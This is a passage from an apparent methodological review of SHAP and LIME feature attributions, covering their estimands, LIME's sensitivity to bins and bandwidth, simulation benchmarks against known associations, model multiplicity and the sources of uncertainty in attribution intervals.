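Many people defend marginal SHAP despite this weakness. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) does so on causal grounds. It distinguishes a person's real attributes from the numbers someone enters into a program. Typing in a different age doesn't change the income on the next line, so setting one input leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. The expected output after such an intervention is exactly the payout that marginal SHAP uses. Conditional SHAP treats a known age as evidence about income,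 and so can give credit to an input that the program ignores. In the paper's example, a program returns x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ a value of 0.25 or −0.25.

This is a good argument about programs. Janzing and colleagues state explicitly that the effect is on the system's output, and that their reasoning requires no knowledge of causal relations in the outside world. Their argument therefore cannot show that a marginal SHAP value is a causal effect on the outcome. It also does not show that the value measures an association, because that depends on the model being right at every combination of covariate values that SHAP evaluates.

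By contrast, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating covariates as independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. But they treat the conditional values as the true ones, which is the point in dispute. By their standard, the marginal value of zero for x₂ in the model 2x₁ + x₃ is wrong, although it is right by Janzing's.

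The objection about impossible combinations depends less on that choice. Chen and colleagues credit it to Frye and colleagues, and the title of *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reflects the same concern. The manifold is the region where real cases lie. Conditional SHAP avoids the problem, but it needs the conditional distributions of the covariates, which a perfect model of the outcome does not provide.

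*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third definition, in which setting a covariate also changes any other covariates it causes. For 2x₁ + x₃, the value for x₂ can match either marginal or conditional SHAP, depending on why x₁ and x₂ are correlated. If they share a common cause, setting x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged, and x₂ gets zero, as in marginal SHAP. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ shifts x₁, and x₂ gets 0.8x₂, as in conditional SHAP. A correlation of 0.8 is consistent with both causal structures, so the analyst has to know beforehand which one holds.

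Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose. They call marginal SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", and support each label with an experiment. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's covariates to their means one at a time, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster in the marginal order than in the conditional order, because the marginal SHAP value, βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), is exactly how much the log-odds fall when xⱼ is set to its mean.

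The second experiment is more directly about associations. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response, which they defined as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, and Chen and colleagues take this as evidence for using conditional SHAP when the aim is to learn about the world.

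With a perfect model, marginal SHAP would have won. The true regression function has equal coefficients for the 40 genes and zero for the other 960, so marginal SHAP would have identified exactly those 40, while conditional SHAP would also have given some credit to every gene correlated with them. Conditional SHAP won in this experiment because it compensated for an error in the lasso, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP returned some credit to the dropped genes. Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit from marginal SHAP when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated covariates.

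## What does a LIME coefficient estimate?

With a perfect model, a SHAP value depends only on the population and the version of SHAP. A LIME coefficient also depends on how the software draws the altered copies of a case, weights them and codes their covariates. Two analysts with different settings can get different coefficients for the same case and model, however many copies they use.

LIME chooses the intercept b₀ and the coefficients b₁, …, b_d that minimise

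Σᵢ πᵢ [f(xᵢ) − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzᵢⱼ]²

where xᵢ is the i-th copy, πᵢ is its weight and zᵢⱼ is the coded value of its covariate j. As the number of copies grows, the sums approach expectations over the distribution of copies, and the coefficients approach fixed values that depend only on f and on the settings.

The limit is easiest to interpret when zᵢⱼ is the covariate's raw value. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied such a version. It draws copies from a normal distribution centred on the case, with covariance matrix Σ, and weights them equally. The coefficients then approach

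Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is a random copy. They proved that this equals the average gradient of f over the copies, so each coefficient is the model's average slope in one covariate near the case.

The standard software for tables instead divides each covariate into bins, by default at the quartiles, and sets zᵢⱼ to 1 if the copy is in the same bin as the case and to 0 otherwise. The user sees a coefficient for "age between 35 and 50", for example, rather than one for age.

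### What the bandwidth does

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the limit for binned LIME when the model is linear. They drew copies from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and gave each copy the weight exp(−‖x − ξ‖²/2ν²), where ξ is the case and ν is the bandwidth. If the model has slope aⱼ in covariate j, the coefficient approaches

−aⱼθⱼ / [αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)]

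Here αⱼ is the weighted share of copies in the case's bin, and θⱼ depends on the bin's edges and the bandwidth. Working through their definitions gives a simpler reading:

bⱼ = aⱼ × (weighted mean of xⱼ inside the case's bin − weighted mean of xⱼ outside it)

The coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative aⱼ, but the multiplier can be negative. It is always negative for a person in the lowest bin, because the mean inside that bin is below the mean outside. If a model's predictions fall with age, people in the lowest age bin will therefore get a positive coefficient for age. This coefficient correctly indicates that predictions are higher inside the bin than outside it, but its sign is the opposite of the slope's.

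The multiplier also changes the size of the reported effect. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a bandwidth of 1, Garreau and von Luxburg found coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. When they reduced the bandwidth to 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared. They advise against giving much weight to the coefficients' values.

The second coefficient disappears because the weights move the centre of the copies from μ towards the case, and move it further when the bandwidth is narrower. If the centre is at the midpoint of the bin, the means inside and outside the bin are equal and the coefficient is zero. For a standard normal covariate with a slope of 1, and a case at 0.6 in the quartile bin from 0 to 0.67, the coefficient is 0.43 with a very wide bandwidth, 0.05 with a bandwidth of 1, zero at 0.88 and −0.25 at 0.5.

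Sign changes are common in real data too. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on 20 covariates from the German credit records of 1,000 people. Halving LIME's bandwidth reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients.

### From four bins to five

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default software. For each covariate it picks a bin, all bins being equally likely, and draws a value within it from a truncated normal distribution. The weight of a copy depends only on m, the number of covariates on which its bin differs from the case's: exp(−m/2ν²). Their limit holds for any bounded model without a penalty, and rearranging it gives

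bⱼ = (weighted mean of f over copies in the case's bin for covariate j) − (weighted mean of f over all other copies)

For a linear model, the coefficient estimates the slope times the difference between the covariate's mean in the case's bin and the average of its means in the other bins. This does not depend on the bandwidth ν. Every copy outside the case's bin loses the same proportion of its weight, however far away its bin is, so changing ν changes the total weight of those copies but not the covariate's average among them. In the earlier analysis, the weight depended on the exact distance, so nearby copies outside the bin counted for more than distant ones.

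The number of bins still matters, however. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the same case under the same linear model with four bins and then with five. There were ten covariates, each spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the case was near the centre. With five bins, all ten coefficients fell to near zero. The multipliers show why:

| Number of bins | Multiplier of the slope, from the lowest bin to the highest |
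|---|---|
| 4 | −10, −3.33, 3.33, 10 |
| 5 | −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 |

With five bins, a central case falls in the middle bin, whose mean equals the average of the other four bins' means. With four bins there is no middle bin, and cases at −0.1 and 0.1 get coefficients of opposite sign. Cases in the same bin on every covariate get the same coefficients.

When covariates interact, the bandwidth matters again, and the default is wide. For d covariates, Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d) and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as 0.75√d. With these bandwidths, a copy that shares no bin with the case has 51% and 41%, respectively, of the weight of a copy that shares every bin, for any d. For the exclusive-or of two coins, a bandwidth of 0.75√d gives each coin a coefficient of size 0.22. Adding eight irrelevant covariates widens the default bandwidth and reduces this to 0.04, although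 flipping either coin still switches the prediction between 0 and 1.

LIME can also give a covariate a large coefficient when the model's predictions are constant around the case being explained. This can happen if a tree model's predictions rise in a distant region that shares a bin with the case on that covariate. Amoukou and Brunel report a similar problem for a model that uses some covariates when x₆ is negative and others when it is positive. LIME draws copies of the case with x₆ on both sides of zero, so its coefficients mix the two rules.

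### Comparison with a logistic regression coefficient

| | Logistic regression | Default LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to | observed outcomes | the model's outputs for invented copies |
| Units | log-odds per unit of the covariate | predicted probability, case's bin against the other bins |
| Reference distribution | the sampled population | independent draws, with all bins equally likely |
| Other covariates | held fixed | drawn independently of covariate j |
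| Penalty | none in the ordinary version | ridge, sometimes with a limit on the number of covariates |

The difference in units remains when LIME is fitted on the log-odds scale. Suppose a covariate is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the true log-odds rise by 0.1 per unit, which corresponds to an adjusted odds ratio of 1.11. With four bins, exponentiating the LIME coefficient gives 0.37, 0.72, 1.40 or 2.72, depending on the person's bin. The nearest regression equivalent is the coefficient on an indicator for being in that bin, with a reference group that changes from person to person.

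LIME's independent draws have much the same consequences as those of marginal SHAP, including predictions for impossible combinations of values. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any bounded model, a proxy that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. But a covariate that the model uses can also get a coefficient of zero, as the middle bin shows.

Wilming and colleagues conclude from the proportionality result for linear models that a suppressor variable keeps its weight in LIME. In their example, LIME with raw covariate values returns the true log-odds weights, 6.94 for the informative covariate and −7.03 for the suppressor. It therefore ranks the suppressor first, unlike mean absolute SHAP. Drawing correlated copies would not change these coefficients, because a linear surrogate reproduces a linear model wherever the copies lie.

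Generating more copies reduces the influence of LIME's ridge penalty, as collecting more cases would in a ridge regression on real data. With 5,000 copies, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the default penalty of 1 had almost no effect, but a penalty of 1,000 pulled the coefficients towards zero. They also state that all coefficients vanish as the bandwidth approaches zero. For a linear model, the bandwidth has no effect on the least-squares coefficients, so this shrinkage must come from the ridge penalty, which dominates once most copies have negligible weight.

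Some published settings may be in that range. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used ridge regression, 200 copies and a kernel width of 0.1. A copy one unit from the case would have a weight of e⁻⁵⁰ under the distance formula above.

A coefficient can also be zero because LIME limits the number of covariates. If LIME reports only the top five, an omitted covariate contributed less to the surrogate for this case than those five did, but it may still be strongly associated with the outcome.

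### Averaging over cases

Researchers who want one number per covariate may average the local coefficients. With raw covariate values, the result is the model's average slope over the population, smoothed slightly by the perturbations. If the model equals the true probability and the perturbations are small, this approaches the average marginal effect, which describes a conditional association. This requires continuous covariates, a probability that changes smoothly, and perturbed copies that stay where real cases lie. A fitted model must also have the right slopes, which accurate predictions do not guarantee. The predictions of a tree ensemble are flat between splits, so tiny perturbations give a slope of zero almost everywhere. Even with a perfect model, if risk is U-shaped, the negative and positive slopes can cancel and average to zero.

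If the covariates are jointly normal, the average slopes of the true probability are the coefficients from an ordinary linear regression of the yes/no outcome on the covariates. The formula of Agarwal and colleagues holds for any invertible covariance matrix, so it applies to the whole population, with covariance matrix S, and gives average slopes of S⁻¹cov(X, f(X)). Since f(X) is the expected outcome given the covariates, cov(X, f(X)) equals cov(X, Y), and S⁻¹cov(X, Y) is the formula for the regression coefficients. A researcher with such covariates could skip the classifier and LIME and run the regression, which also supplies standard errors.

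With the default quartile bins, averaging the coefficients over people gives zero, because each bin holds the same number of people and the multipliers −10, −3.33, 3.33 and 10 add up to zero. The same cancellation occurs for every additive model, whatever the shape of its curves. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the sign, and the result depends on the number of bins. It is 6.67 times the slope with four bins and 6 times with five.

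Plotting the coefficients by bin is better. If the model is additive and LIME uses four bins, three quarters of a bin's coefficient equals the average prediction in that bin minus the overall average. This difference is also the average marginal SHAP value in the bin, apart from small mismatches between the values LIME draws and the data. If the model is right, the plot shows the direction and shape of the conditional association.

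### Recent variants

Most variants from 2025 and 2026 change which copies LIME uses or how it weights them. *Green LIME* (2025) chooses the copies with experimental design methods, and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) replaces LIME's cosine distance with the Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions. Both still estimate a local linear summary of f, under a different definition of "local". *ABLE* (2025) builds its local models from adversarial pairs, points on either side of the boundary between predicted classes, so its coefficients describe the direction of that boundary instead of the slope of the probability. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports surrogates that match the model more closely than LIME's do, but if the model is wrong, a closer match doesn't make them describe the outcome any better.

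Other methods use real cases. MAPLE, an older method described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, weights the training cases with a tree ensemble and then fits a local linear model to them. This model is a local regression and can estimate a local association if it is fitted to observed outcomes, but it still describes f if it is fitted to predictions.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to remove suppressors from explanations. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from LIME's surrogate, weights real cases by their distance from the case being explained, and regresses each covariate on the surrogate's output ỹ. Without a penalty, the estimand is the weighted covariance of the covariate with ỹ, divided by the weighted variance of ỹ. They use ỹ instead of the real outcome because regressing on the outcome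 would explain the task, not the model.

In Gjølbye and colleagues' example, the outcome depends on whether two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The covariates are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, so the third is a suppressor. They argue that PatternLocal gives the suppressor exactly zero weight with any kernel that depends only on distance, but their derivation uses covariances for the whole population, and weighting by distance changes these. Suppose all three hidden variables have variance 1, and the kernel is normal with standard deviation 1. For a case with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the surrogate's weights are proportional to 2, 1 and −1, and PatternLocal's to 0.92, 0.58 and −0.17. PatternLocal reduces the suppressor's share but doesn't remove it, and the reduction is smaller with a narrower kernel. In image benchmarks with known answers, PatternLocal still clearly improved on LIME, though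 simple edge detectors did as well or better in one setting with correlated noise.

Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, uses the observed outcomes. It groups cases in which the covariates have similar importance, then measures how much predictive accuracy falls within each group when a model omits a given covariate. With optimal models, this estimand is a conditional association within the group. It has no sign, and it is near zero for both of two nearly duplicate covariates. The grouping can also fail, as Amoukou and Brunel show with a model that returns x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative. The importance scores are the same for both signs of x₁, so R-LOCO cannot separate the two regions, even though x₂ has opposite slopes in them.

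## How well do SHAP and LIME recover known associations from data?

Of the 181 business papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME. Nearly all (97.8%) interpreted the size of the attributions as importance, and 75.4% interpreted their direction. Wang and colleagues counted 42.5% as making claims about the real outcome, including papers with non-causal wording such as "X is associated with higher Y."

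The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. The reviewers stopped their general search once they had 150 suitable papers, so the sample was not random and the overall rate depends on the mix of journals. The reviewers didn't count a paper if it explicitly limited its interpretation to the model. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* (2026), for example, sets such a limit by stating that its SHAP values are properties of the fitted model and do not correspond to adjusted associations. It reports the coefficients of a prespecified regression alongside them.

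Checking the other papers' claims would require knowing the true associations, which usually means simulating data. Wang and colleagues' app-download data are a small example. They generated each person's score from standardised covariates, so the coefficients are comparable. Privacy concern had the largest coefficient in magnitude (−2.0), followed by tech savviness (1.2) and peer influence (0.8), but peer influence ranked first in the SHAP plot. This is probably because privacy concern and tech savviness had a correlation of about 0.63 and coefficients of opposite sign, so each masked much of the other's association with the score. The covariance between tech savviness and the score is only 1.2 − 2.0 × 0.63 = −0.06, so a classifier that builds trees one split at a time gains almost nothing by splitting on tech savviness first.

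### The 81 datasets

Wang and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied four factors and used every combination:

- number of covariates: 10, 20 or 30
- correlation between one pair of covariates: 0, 0.5 or 1
- number of squared terms: 0, 5 or 10
- number of interaction terms: 0, 5 or 10

They drew the coefficients at random between −1 and 1. For each dataset, they trained models from several families, including boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, and kept the one that performed best in validation. They ran SHAP and LIME on this model and scored the results in two ways.

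Direction alignment is the share of cases in which an explainer matches the direction of the true change in the outcome when one covariate changes and the others stay fixed. For SHAP, the direction is whether the covariate's SHAP value rises or falls. For LIME, it comes from the sign of the coefficient. If the true change is negligible, the explainer's change only has to be small too. Wang and colleagues averaged this score over the five covariates with the largest attributions, so it gives little information about weaker covariates, whose direction is presumably harder to recover.

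Strength alignment is the rank correlation between two orderings of the covariates, one from the fitted model and one from the true data-generating process:

1 − 6 Σ Dⱼ² / [d(d² − 1)]

Here Dⱼ is the difference between covariate j's two ranks and d is the number of covariates. Both rankings use the mean absolute SHAP value or, for LIME, the mean absolute coefficient.

Average alignment was high, and SHAP did better than LIME. But in the worst datasets, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment both fell to about 0.5. For direction, 0.5 is no better than chance. For strength, the rank correlation would be 0.45 if the most important of ten covariates dropped to last place and the others kept their order.

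More accurate models gave better explanations. Wang and colleagues trained XGBoost models in four accuracy bands between 70% and 90%, and each increase of five percentage points was associated with a 0.104 rise in SHAP's direction alignment. Correlation, squared terms and interactions were all associated with lower alignment. Correlation had the largest effect, and they consider the other two of limited practical importance. The number of covariates had little effect.

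The noise was the same in all 81 datasets, so a less accurate model was usually a worse approximation of the truth. Accuracy is harder to use as a guide in real data, where it also depends on how predictable the outcome is. Wang and colleagues attribute the app model's 72% accuracy in part to the noise they had added. A perfect model of a noisy outcome might have lower accuracy (say, 72%) than a poor model of a more predictable one (say, 90%).

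### What the two scores test

Strength alignment gets its "true" ranking by applying SHAP or LIME to the data-generating process, so a model that matched this process exactly would score 1 whatever the explainer's faults. For example, the earlier rare exposure has a much larger odds ratio than the common covariate, but mean absolute SHAP would rank it lower in both the true and fitted rankings, and the alignment would be perfect. Strength alignment measures how much the fitted model's errors change the SHAP ranking, not whether SHAP is the right estimand.

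Direction alignment is a more independent test because its ground truth does not involve SHAP, and even a perfect model can score below 1. Suppose the true score is x₁ + 2x₁x₂, where the covariates are independent and standard normal. The SHAP value of x₁ is then x₁ + x₁x₂. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the true score by 1 + 2x₂ and the SHAP value by 1 + x₂. These changes have opposite signs when x₂ is between −1 and −0.5, which happens in 15% of cases. No amount of data would therefore raise the direction alignment for x₁ much above 0.85.

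In a third of the datasets, the correlated pair has a correlation of exactly 1, so the two covariates are copies of each other. If their coefficients are 0.8 and −0.7, the data determine only the sum, 0.1. Marginal SHAP applied to the true process still gives both covariates high importance. A fitted model that gave them little importance would therefore score lower, even though it was consistent with the data. This may explain part of the effect of correlation.

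The test was easy in other respects. Wang and colleagues added little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and set the outcome to yes whenever the resulting probability exceeded one half. With ten covariates and no squared or interaction terms, about 93% of cases have a true probability of yes above 95% or below 5%. Few outcomes in business or medicine are that predictable. Each dataset also had at most one pair of correlated covariates, while real datasets usually have many.

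A simulation in *φ-Table* (2025) comes closer to testing the estimand because it computes exact SHAP values from a known response function. The covariates include two with linear effects, one with a symmetric curve, an interacting pair and a correlated proxy. Mean absolute SHAP had only a moderate rank correlation with the absolute coefficients from a linear regression, even though the model being explained had no error. This is partly because a covariate with a symmetric curve can strongly affect the response and still have a linear coefficient near zero. The signs of the truly linear effects were correct every time, but they came from the regression rather than SHAP.

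### When equally good models disagree

Wang and colleagues also took the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other, and ranked the covariates by SHAP under each model. In one dataset with 20 covariates, the same covariate ranked first under one model and eleventh under another. On average, a covariate's best and worst ranks differed by about 10% of the number of covariates, or two places out of 20.

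Many models can predict about equally well but use the covariates differently. This is called model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, and it can arise when two covariates are nearly identical. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, and the true log-odds are 2x₁. A model whose log-odds are x₁ + x₂ differs from the true model by x₁ − x₂, which has a variance of only 0.02, compared with 4 for the true log-odds, so the two models are almost equally accurate. Yet marginal SHAP gives x₂ no credit under the true model and half the credit under the other.

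The problem also occurs with logistic regression. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* (2026) used it on data from 1,961 people. Predictive performance barely changed as the penalty varied over several orders of magnitude, but the models divided credit differently among correlated predictors. The researchers explained the most heavily penalised model within one standard error of the best. This choice makes the attributions more stable, but it does not show that they are more accurate.

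In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-verified proof that no ranking can avoid the problem entirely. When two correlated covariates play symmetric roles, some models that perform almost equally well will give more importance to the first, and others to the second. A ranking must then either change with the model or contradict some of the models, unless it declares a tie. Caraker et al. found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, which they regard as a lower bound.

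How unequally the credit is split depends on the type of model. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive that the covariate the first tree splits on gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as an equally informative covariate, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At ρ = 0.9, it gets 5.3 times as much. The derivation assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits, and they had to add a correction factor to match their experiments. The lasso can give all the credit to one covariate. In random forests, which build their trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

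### Does agreement between models indicate accuracy?

Since anyone can train several models, Wang and colleagues asked whether agreement between them predicts alignment with the truth. They measured agreement in explanations by the rank correlation between two models' importance rankings, and agreement in predictions by how often the models predict the same class. Across the datasets, these had the following correlations with alignment:

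| Explainer | Agreement in | Direction alignment | Strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

Agreement in explanations is a useful warning sign for the strength of SHAP attributions, where it accounts for about 63% of the variance in alignment between datasets (0.792 squared), but it accounts for only 11% for their direction. Wang and colleagues say that agreement in explanations is consistently more informative than agreement in predictions, but it was slightly less informative for SHAP's direction alignment.

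If the models' rankings disagree, at least some of the rankings are wrong, but the models can also agree because they all share an error. The high correlation for strength is partly due to the design, because agreement and strength alignment both compare rankings by mean absolute SHAP. Neither can therefore detect a fault in that measure.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME to 27 near-equal models of wine quality, and LIME ranked the same covariate first under all of them for practically every test case. This agreement doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that the models reflect the true importance of the covariates, because the true importance in these data is unknown and SHAP's top covariate differed in 10–12% of comparisons. The paper attributes LIME's uniformity to its linear surrogates, which tend to pick out the same dominant covariate.

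Wang and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how well averaging the attributions over the ten models worked as a remedy. In the main text, they say that averaging improved direction alignment for SHAP. In the appendix, they report that averaging significantly reduced it and that the only significant improvement was in LIME's strength alignment. By both accounts, some badly misaligned cases remained. Using a background sample of 2,000 cases instead of 500 made no significant difference to SHAP, which suggests that computational noise was not the main problem.

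Averaging over models removes disagreements that come from random choices during training. Caraker and colleagues recommend using at least 25 models, which cut ranking reversals to below 1% in their experiments. If two correlated covariates are equally important, the average will show them as roughly tied. But averaging can't correct an error the models share. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that SHAP and LIME ignore model multiplicity, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites earlier work in favour of reporting importance as a range over many good models.

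### Benchmarks that define the truth differently

SHAP's results in other simulations depend heavily on what counts as the right answer. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, used unconditional association as the right answer. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 64-pixel images in two classes. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting signal, unrelated to the class, affected pixels in the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right pixels are therefore suppressors.

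The explanation methods were tested on logistic regressions trained on the images and scored by AUROC, which here is the probability that a pixel associated with the class receives more importance than an unassociated one. Guessing gives 0.5. LIME levelled off near 0.6 even when the classifier was almost perfectly accurate, and SHAP achieved moderate scores. Methods based on the covariance between each pixel and the classifier's output scored best, close to 1.

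The covariance methods had an advantage because covariance directly measures the kind of association that defined the right answer. If Wilming and colleagues had chosen conditional association instead, nearly all 64 pixels would have counted as important, because the noise was correlated across the whole image and almost any pixel helps to cancel noise in the others. Like the earlier two-covariate example, the benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well LIME and SHAP recover conditional association. SHAP probably did better than LIME because Wilming and colleagues used a version that accounts for correlations and so gives suppressors less credit.

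Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this mismatch by defining several truths and pairing each with its own estimator. One of their examples shows how far the truths can diverge. The outcome is Z × W plus noise, where Z and W are independent and standard normal, and a third covariate, Q, has a correlation ρ with Z. Q alone gives no help in predicting the outcome, and it gives none once Z and W are known. But it does help when only W is known, so it receives Shapley importance. Working through the orders gives these shares of the explained variance:

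| Covariate | Share | Share if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Z | (3 − 2ρ²)/6 | 23% |
| W | (3 + ρ²)/6 | 63.5% |
| Q | ρ²/6 | 13.5% |

Z and W have the same role in the outcome, but W gets almost three times as much credit because no other variable can substitute for it. A benchmark that counted Q as irrelevant would treat Q's 13.5% share as an error, although that is the correct value of this estimand.

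Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated continuous outcomes and used SAGE, the relative of SHAP that divides predictive accuracy among covariates. With ten covariates and curved relationships, the SAGE rankings from boosted trees had an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true Shapley ranking. This correlation covers only the four informative covariates, and the calculation used the covariates' true distribution, which an analyst would have to estimate. Two pretrained foundation models for tables, which need no tuning for each dataset, did about equally well. So error from the fitted model and the calculation remains even when the estimator matches the target.

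### Curves and sequences of events

SHAP did best in a simulated drug trial by Harun, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Exposure-Response Analysis*. They simulated 2,000 patients and trained XGBoost to predict a favourable outcome from drug exposure, a confounder and four irrelevant covariates. They compared the SHAP values with each covariate's true contribution to the log-odds minus its mean, which is what marginal SHAP estimates for an additive model. The estimated curves closely followed the true curves for exposure and for the confounder, whose effect was shaped like an upside-down U. Errors for the confounder were largest at the extremes of its range.

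Careful fitting contributed to this result. Before tuning, XGBoost had an AUROC of 1.0 on the patients it was trained on, although even the true probabilities would achieve only 0.84. The SHAP values for these patients were biased towards their actual outcomes, so Harun and colleagues recommend computing SHAP only for patients left out of training. After tuning, the AUROC for such patients was 0.82, close to the maximum of 0.84, which the researchers could calculate only because they had generated the data.

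Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP on a harder task in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*. They simulated 100,000 people from birth to age 16, with yearly counts of three kinds of adverse experience (labelled Loss, SES and Dynamic). Fixed rules determined twelve disease outcomes. They compared logistic regression, XGBoost and four neural networks. When the outcome depended on a sum of losses that weighted early losses most heavily, SHAP identified losses as the only important covariate and showed their influence declining with age.

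SHAP was less successful when the order of events mattered. One rule required a Dynamic event before the first Loss event, with SES events reducing the effect. The summary plots mostly showed the right kinds of event but not their order. Even a perfect model would not fix this, because a separate average for each covariate or each age cannot represent a rule about sequence.

Other errors came from the models or from the SHAP calculation. The InceptionTime network predicted this outcome almost perfectly, yet for one person who had the outcome, every Dynamic event received a negative SHAP value. Under the rule, an additional Dynamic event can never make the outcome less likely, so a model that followed the rule for every possible history would not produce such values. A model that predicts accurately for typical histories may not give sensible outputs for the unusual ones that SHAP may also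 evaluate. Coupland and colleagues judged plots for only a few individuals by eye, so we don't know how common such errors are.

### Interactions

Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022), in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, tested whether SHAP could detect that a healthy diet was more strongly associated with lower mortality among women than among men. They based their simulation on 47,770 Swedish adults and generated 1,000 cohorts of that size for each of three scenarios. To obtain an odds ratio for each sex, they took the average SHAP value of diet among people with a healthy diet, subtracted the average among those without one, and exponentiated the difference.

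The SHAP-based odds ratios correctly showed the stronger association among women in most cohorts, but the difference between the sexes tended to be too small. Orsini and colleagues found the bias hard to assess because SHAP and logistic regression have different estimands. For a perfect model, though, marginal SHAP should show exactly half the true difference between the sexes on the log scale, as in the earlier example with an interaction. With women making up 48% of the cohort, the results should be:

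| True odds ratio, men / women | SHAP with a perfect model, men / women | Correct direction, SHAP | Correct direction, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 86% | 93% |
| 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.67 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 100% | 100% |

The results from the real cohort fit this explanation. Logistic regression gave odds ratios of 0.75 for men and 0.70 for women, while the SHAP-based odds ratios were 0.74 and 0.72. A reader who treated the SHAP-based values as adjusted odds ratios would underestimate the interaction with sex, and a larger cohort would not correct this error.

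Logistic regression had an advantage over XGBoost because Orsini and colleagues gave it the correct interaction term, whereas XGBoost had to learn the interaction from the data. But their SHAP analysis also relied on knowing which interaction to look for, since they compared the effect of diet between men and women. Finding an unknown interaction is much harder. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) reports simulations with 1,000 cases in which the task was to list the ten most important interactions for a given case. In ten of its settings, TreeSHAP's list contained all the true interactions in at most 15% of runs, and in most of those settings the figure was under 2%. Two methods that look for interactions in the structure of the forest succeeded in practically every run, so the forests had learned the interactions that TreeSHAP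 failed to rank highly.

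## What do error bars around a single fitted model cover?

Real data, unlike these simulations, have no known truth to check attributions against. Several methods instead attach intervals to SHAP and LIME values, and these look like the confidence intervals in a regression table. Most of these methods take the fitted model as given, so the intervals can be very narrow even when the model is wrong about the population.

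### Where the uncertainty comes from

An attribution could have come out differently for at least six reasons. From the last step of the analysis back to the first, they are:

1. **Sampled coalitions or copies.** Kernel SHAP usually evaluates only some of the possible subsets of covariates, and LIME fits its surrogate to a random set of altered copies.
2. **The background sample.** Marginal SHAP draws values for absent covariates from a finite set of cases.
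3. **The cases explained.** Mean absolute SHAP is an average over a particular set of people.
4. **The training sample.** Another sample from the same population would have produced a different model.
5. **Training randomness and tuning.** Random starting values, random subsets of the data and the search for good settings can all change the model, even with the same training data.
6. **The model family.** Boosted trees and a neural network may predict about equally well but use the covariates differently.

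Missing data can add a seventh source of uncertainty. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) removed 40% of the values from a wine-quality dataset and filled the gaps with column means. Alcohol then appeared much less important than it did in the complete data.

| Source of uncertainty | Intervals that reflect it |
|---|---|
| Sampled coalitions or copies | Kernel SHAP standard errors; Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP |
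| Background sample | reruns with new background samples; ranges over possible covariate distributions |
| Cases explained | the φ-table; standard errors of an average over cases |
| Training sample | refits on resampled data; in part, ranges from adding cases to a tree's leaves |
| Training randomness and tuning | refits that also change the random seed and repeat the tuning |
| Model family | none of these |

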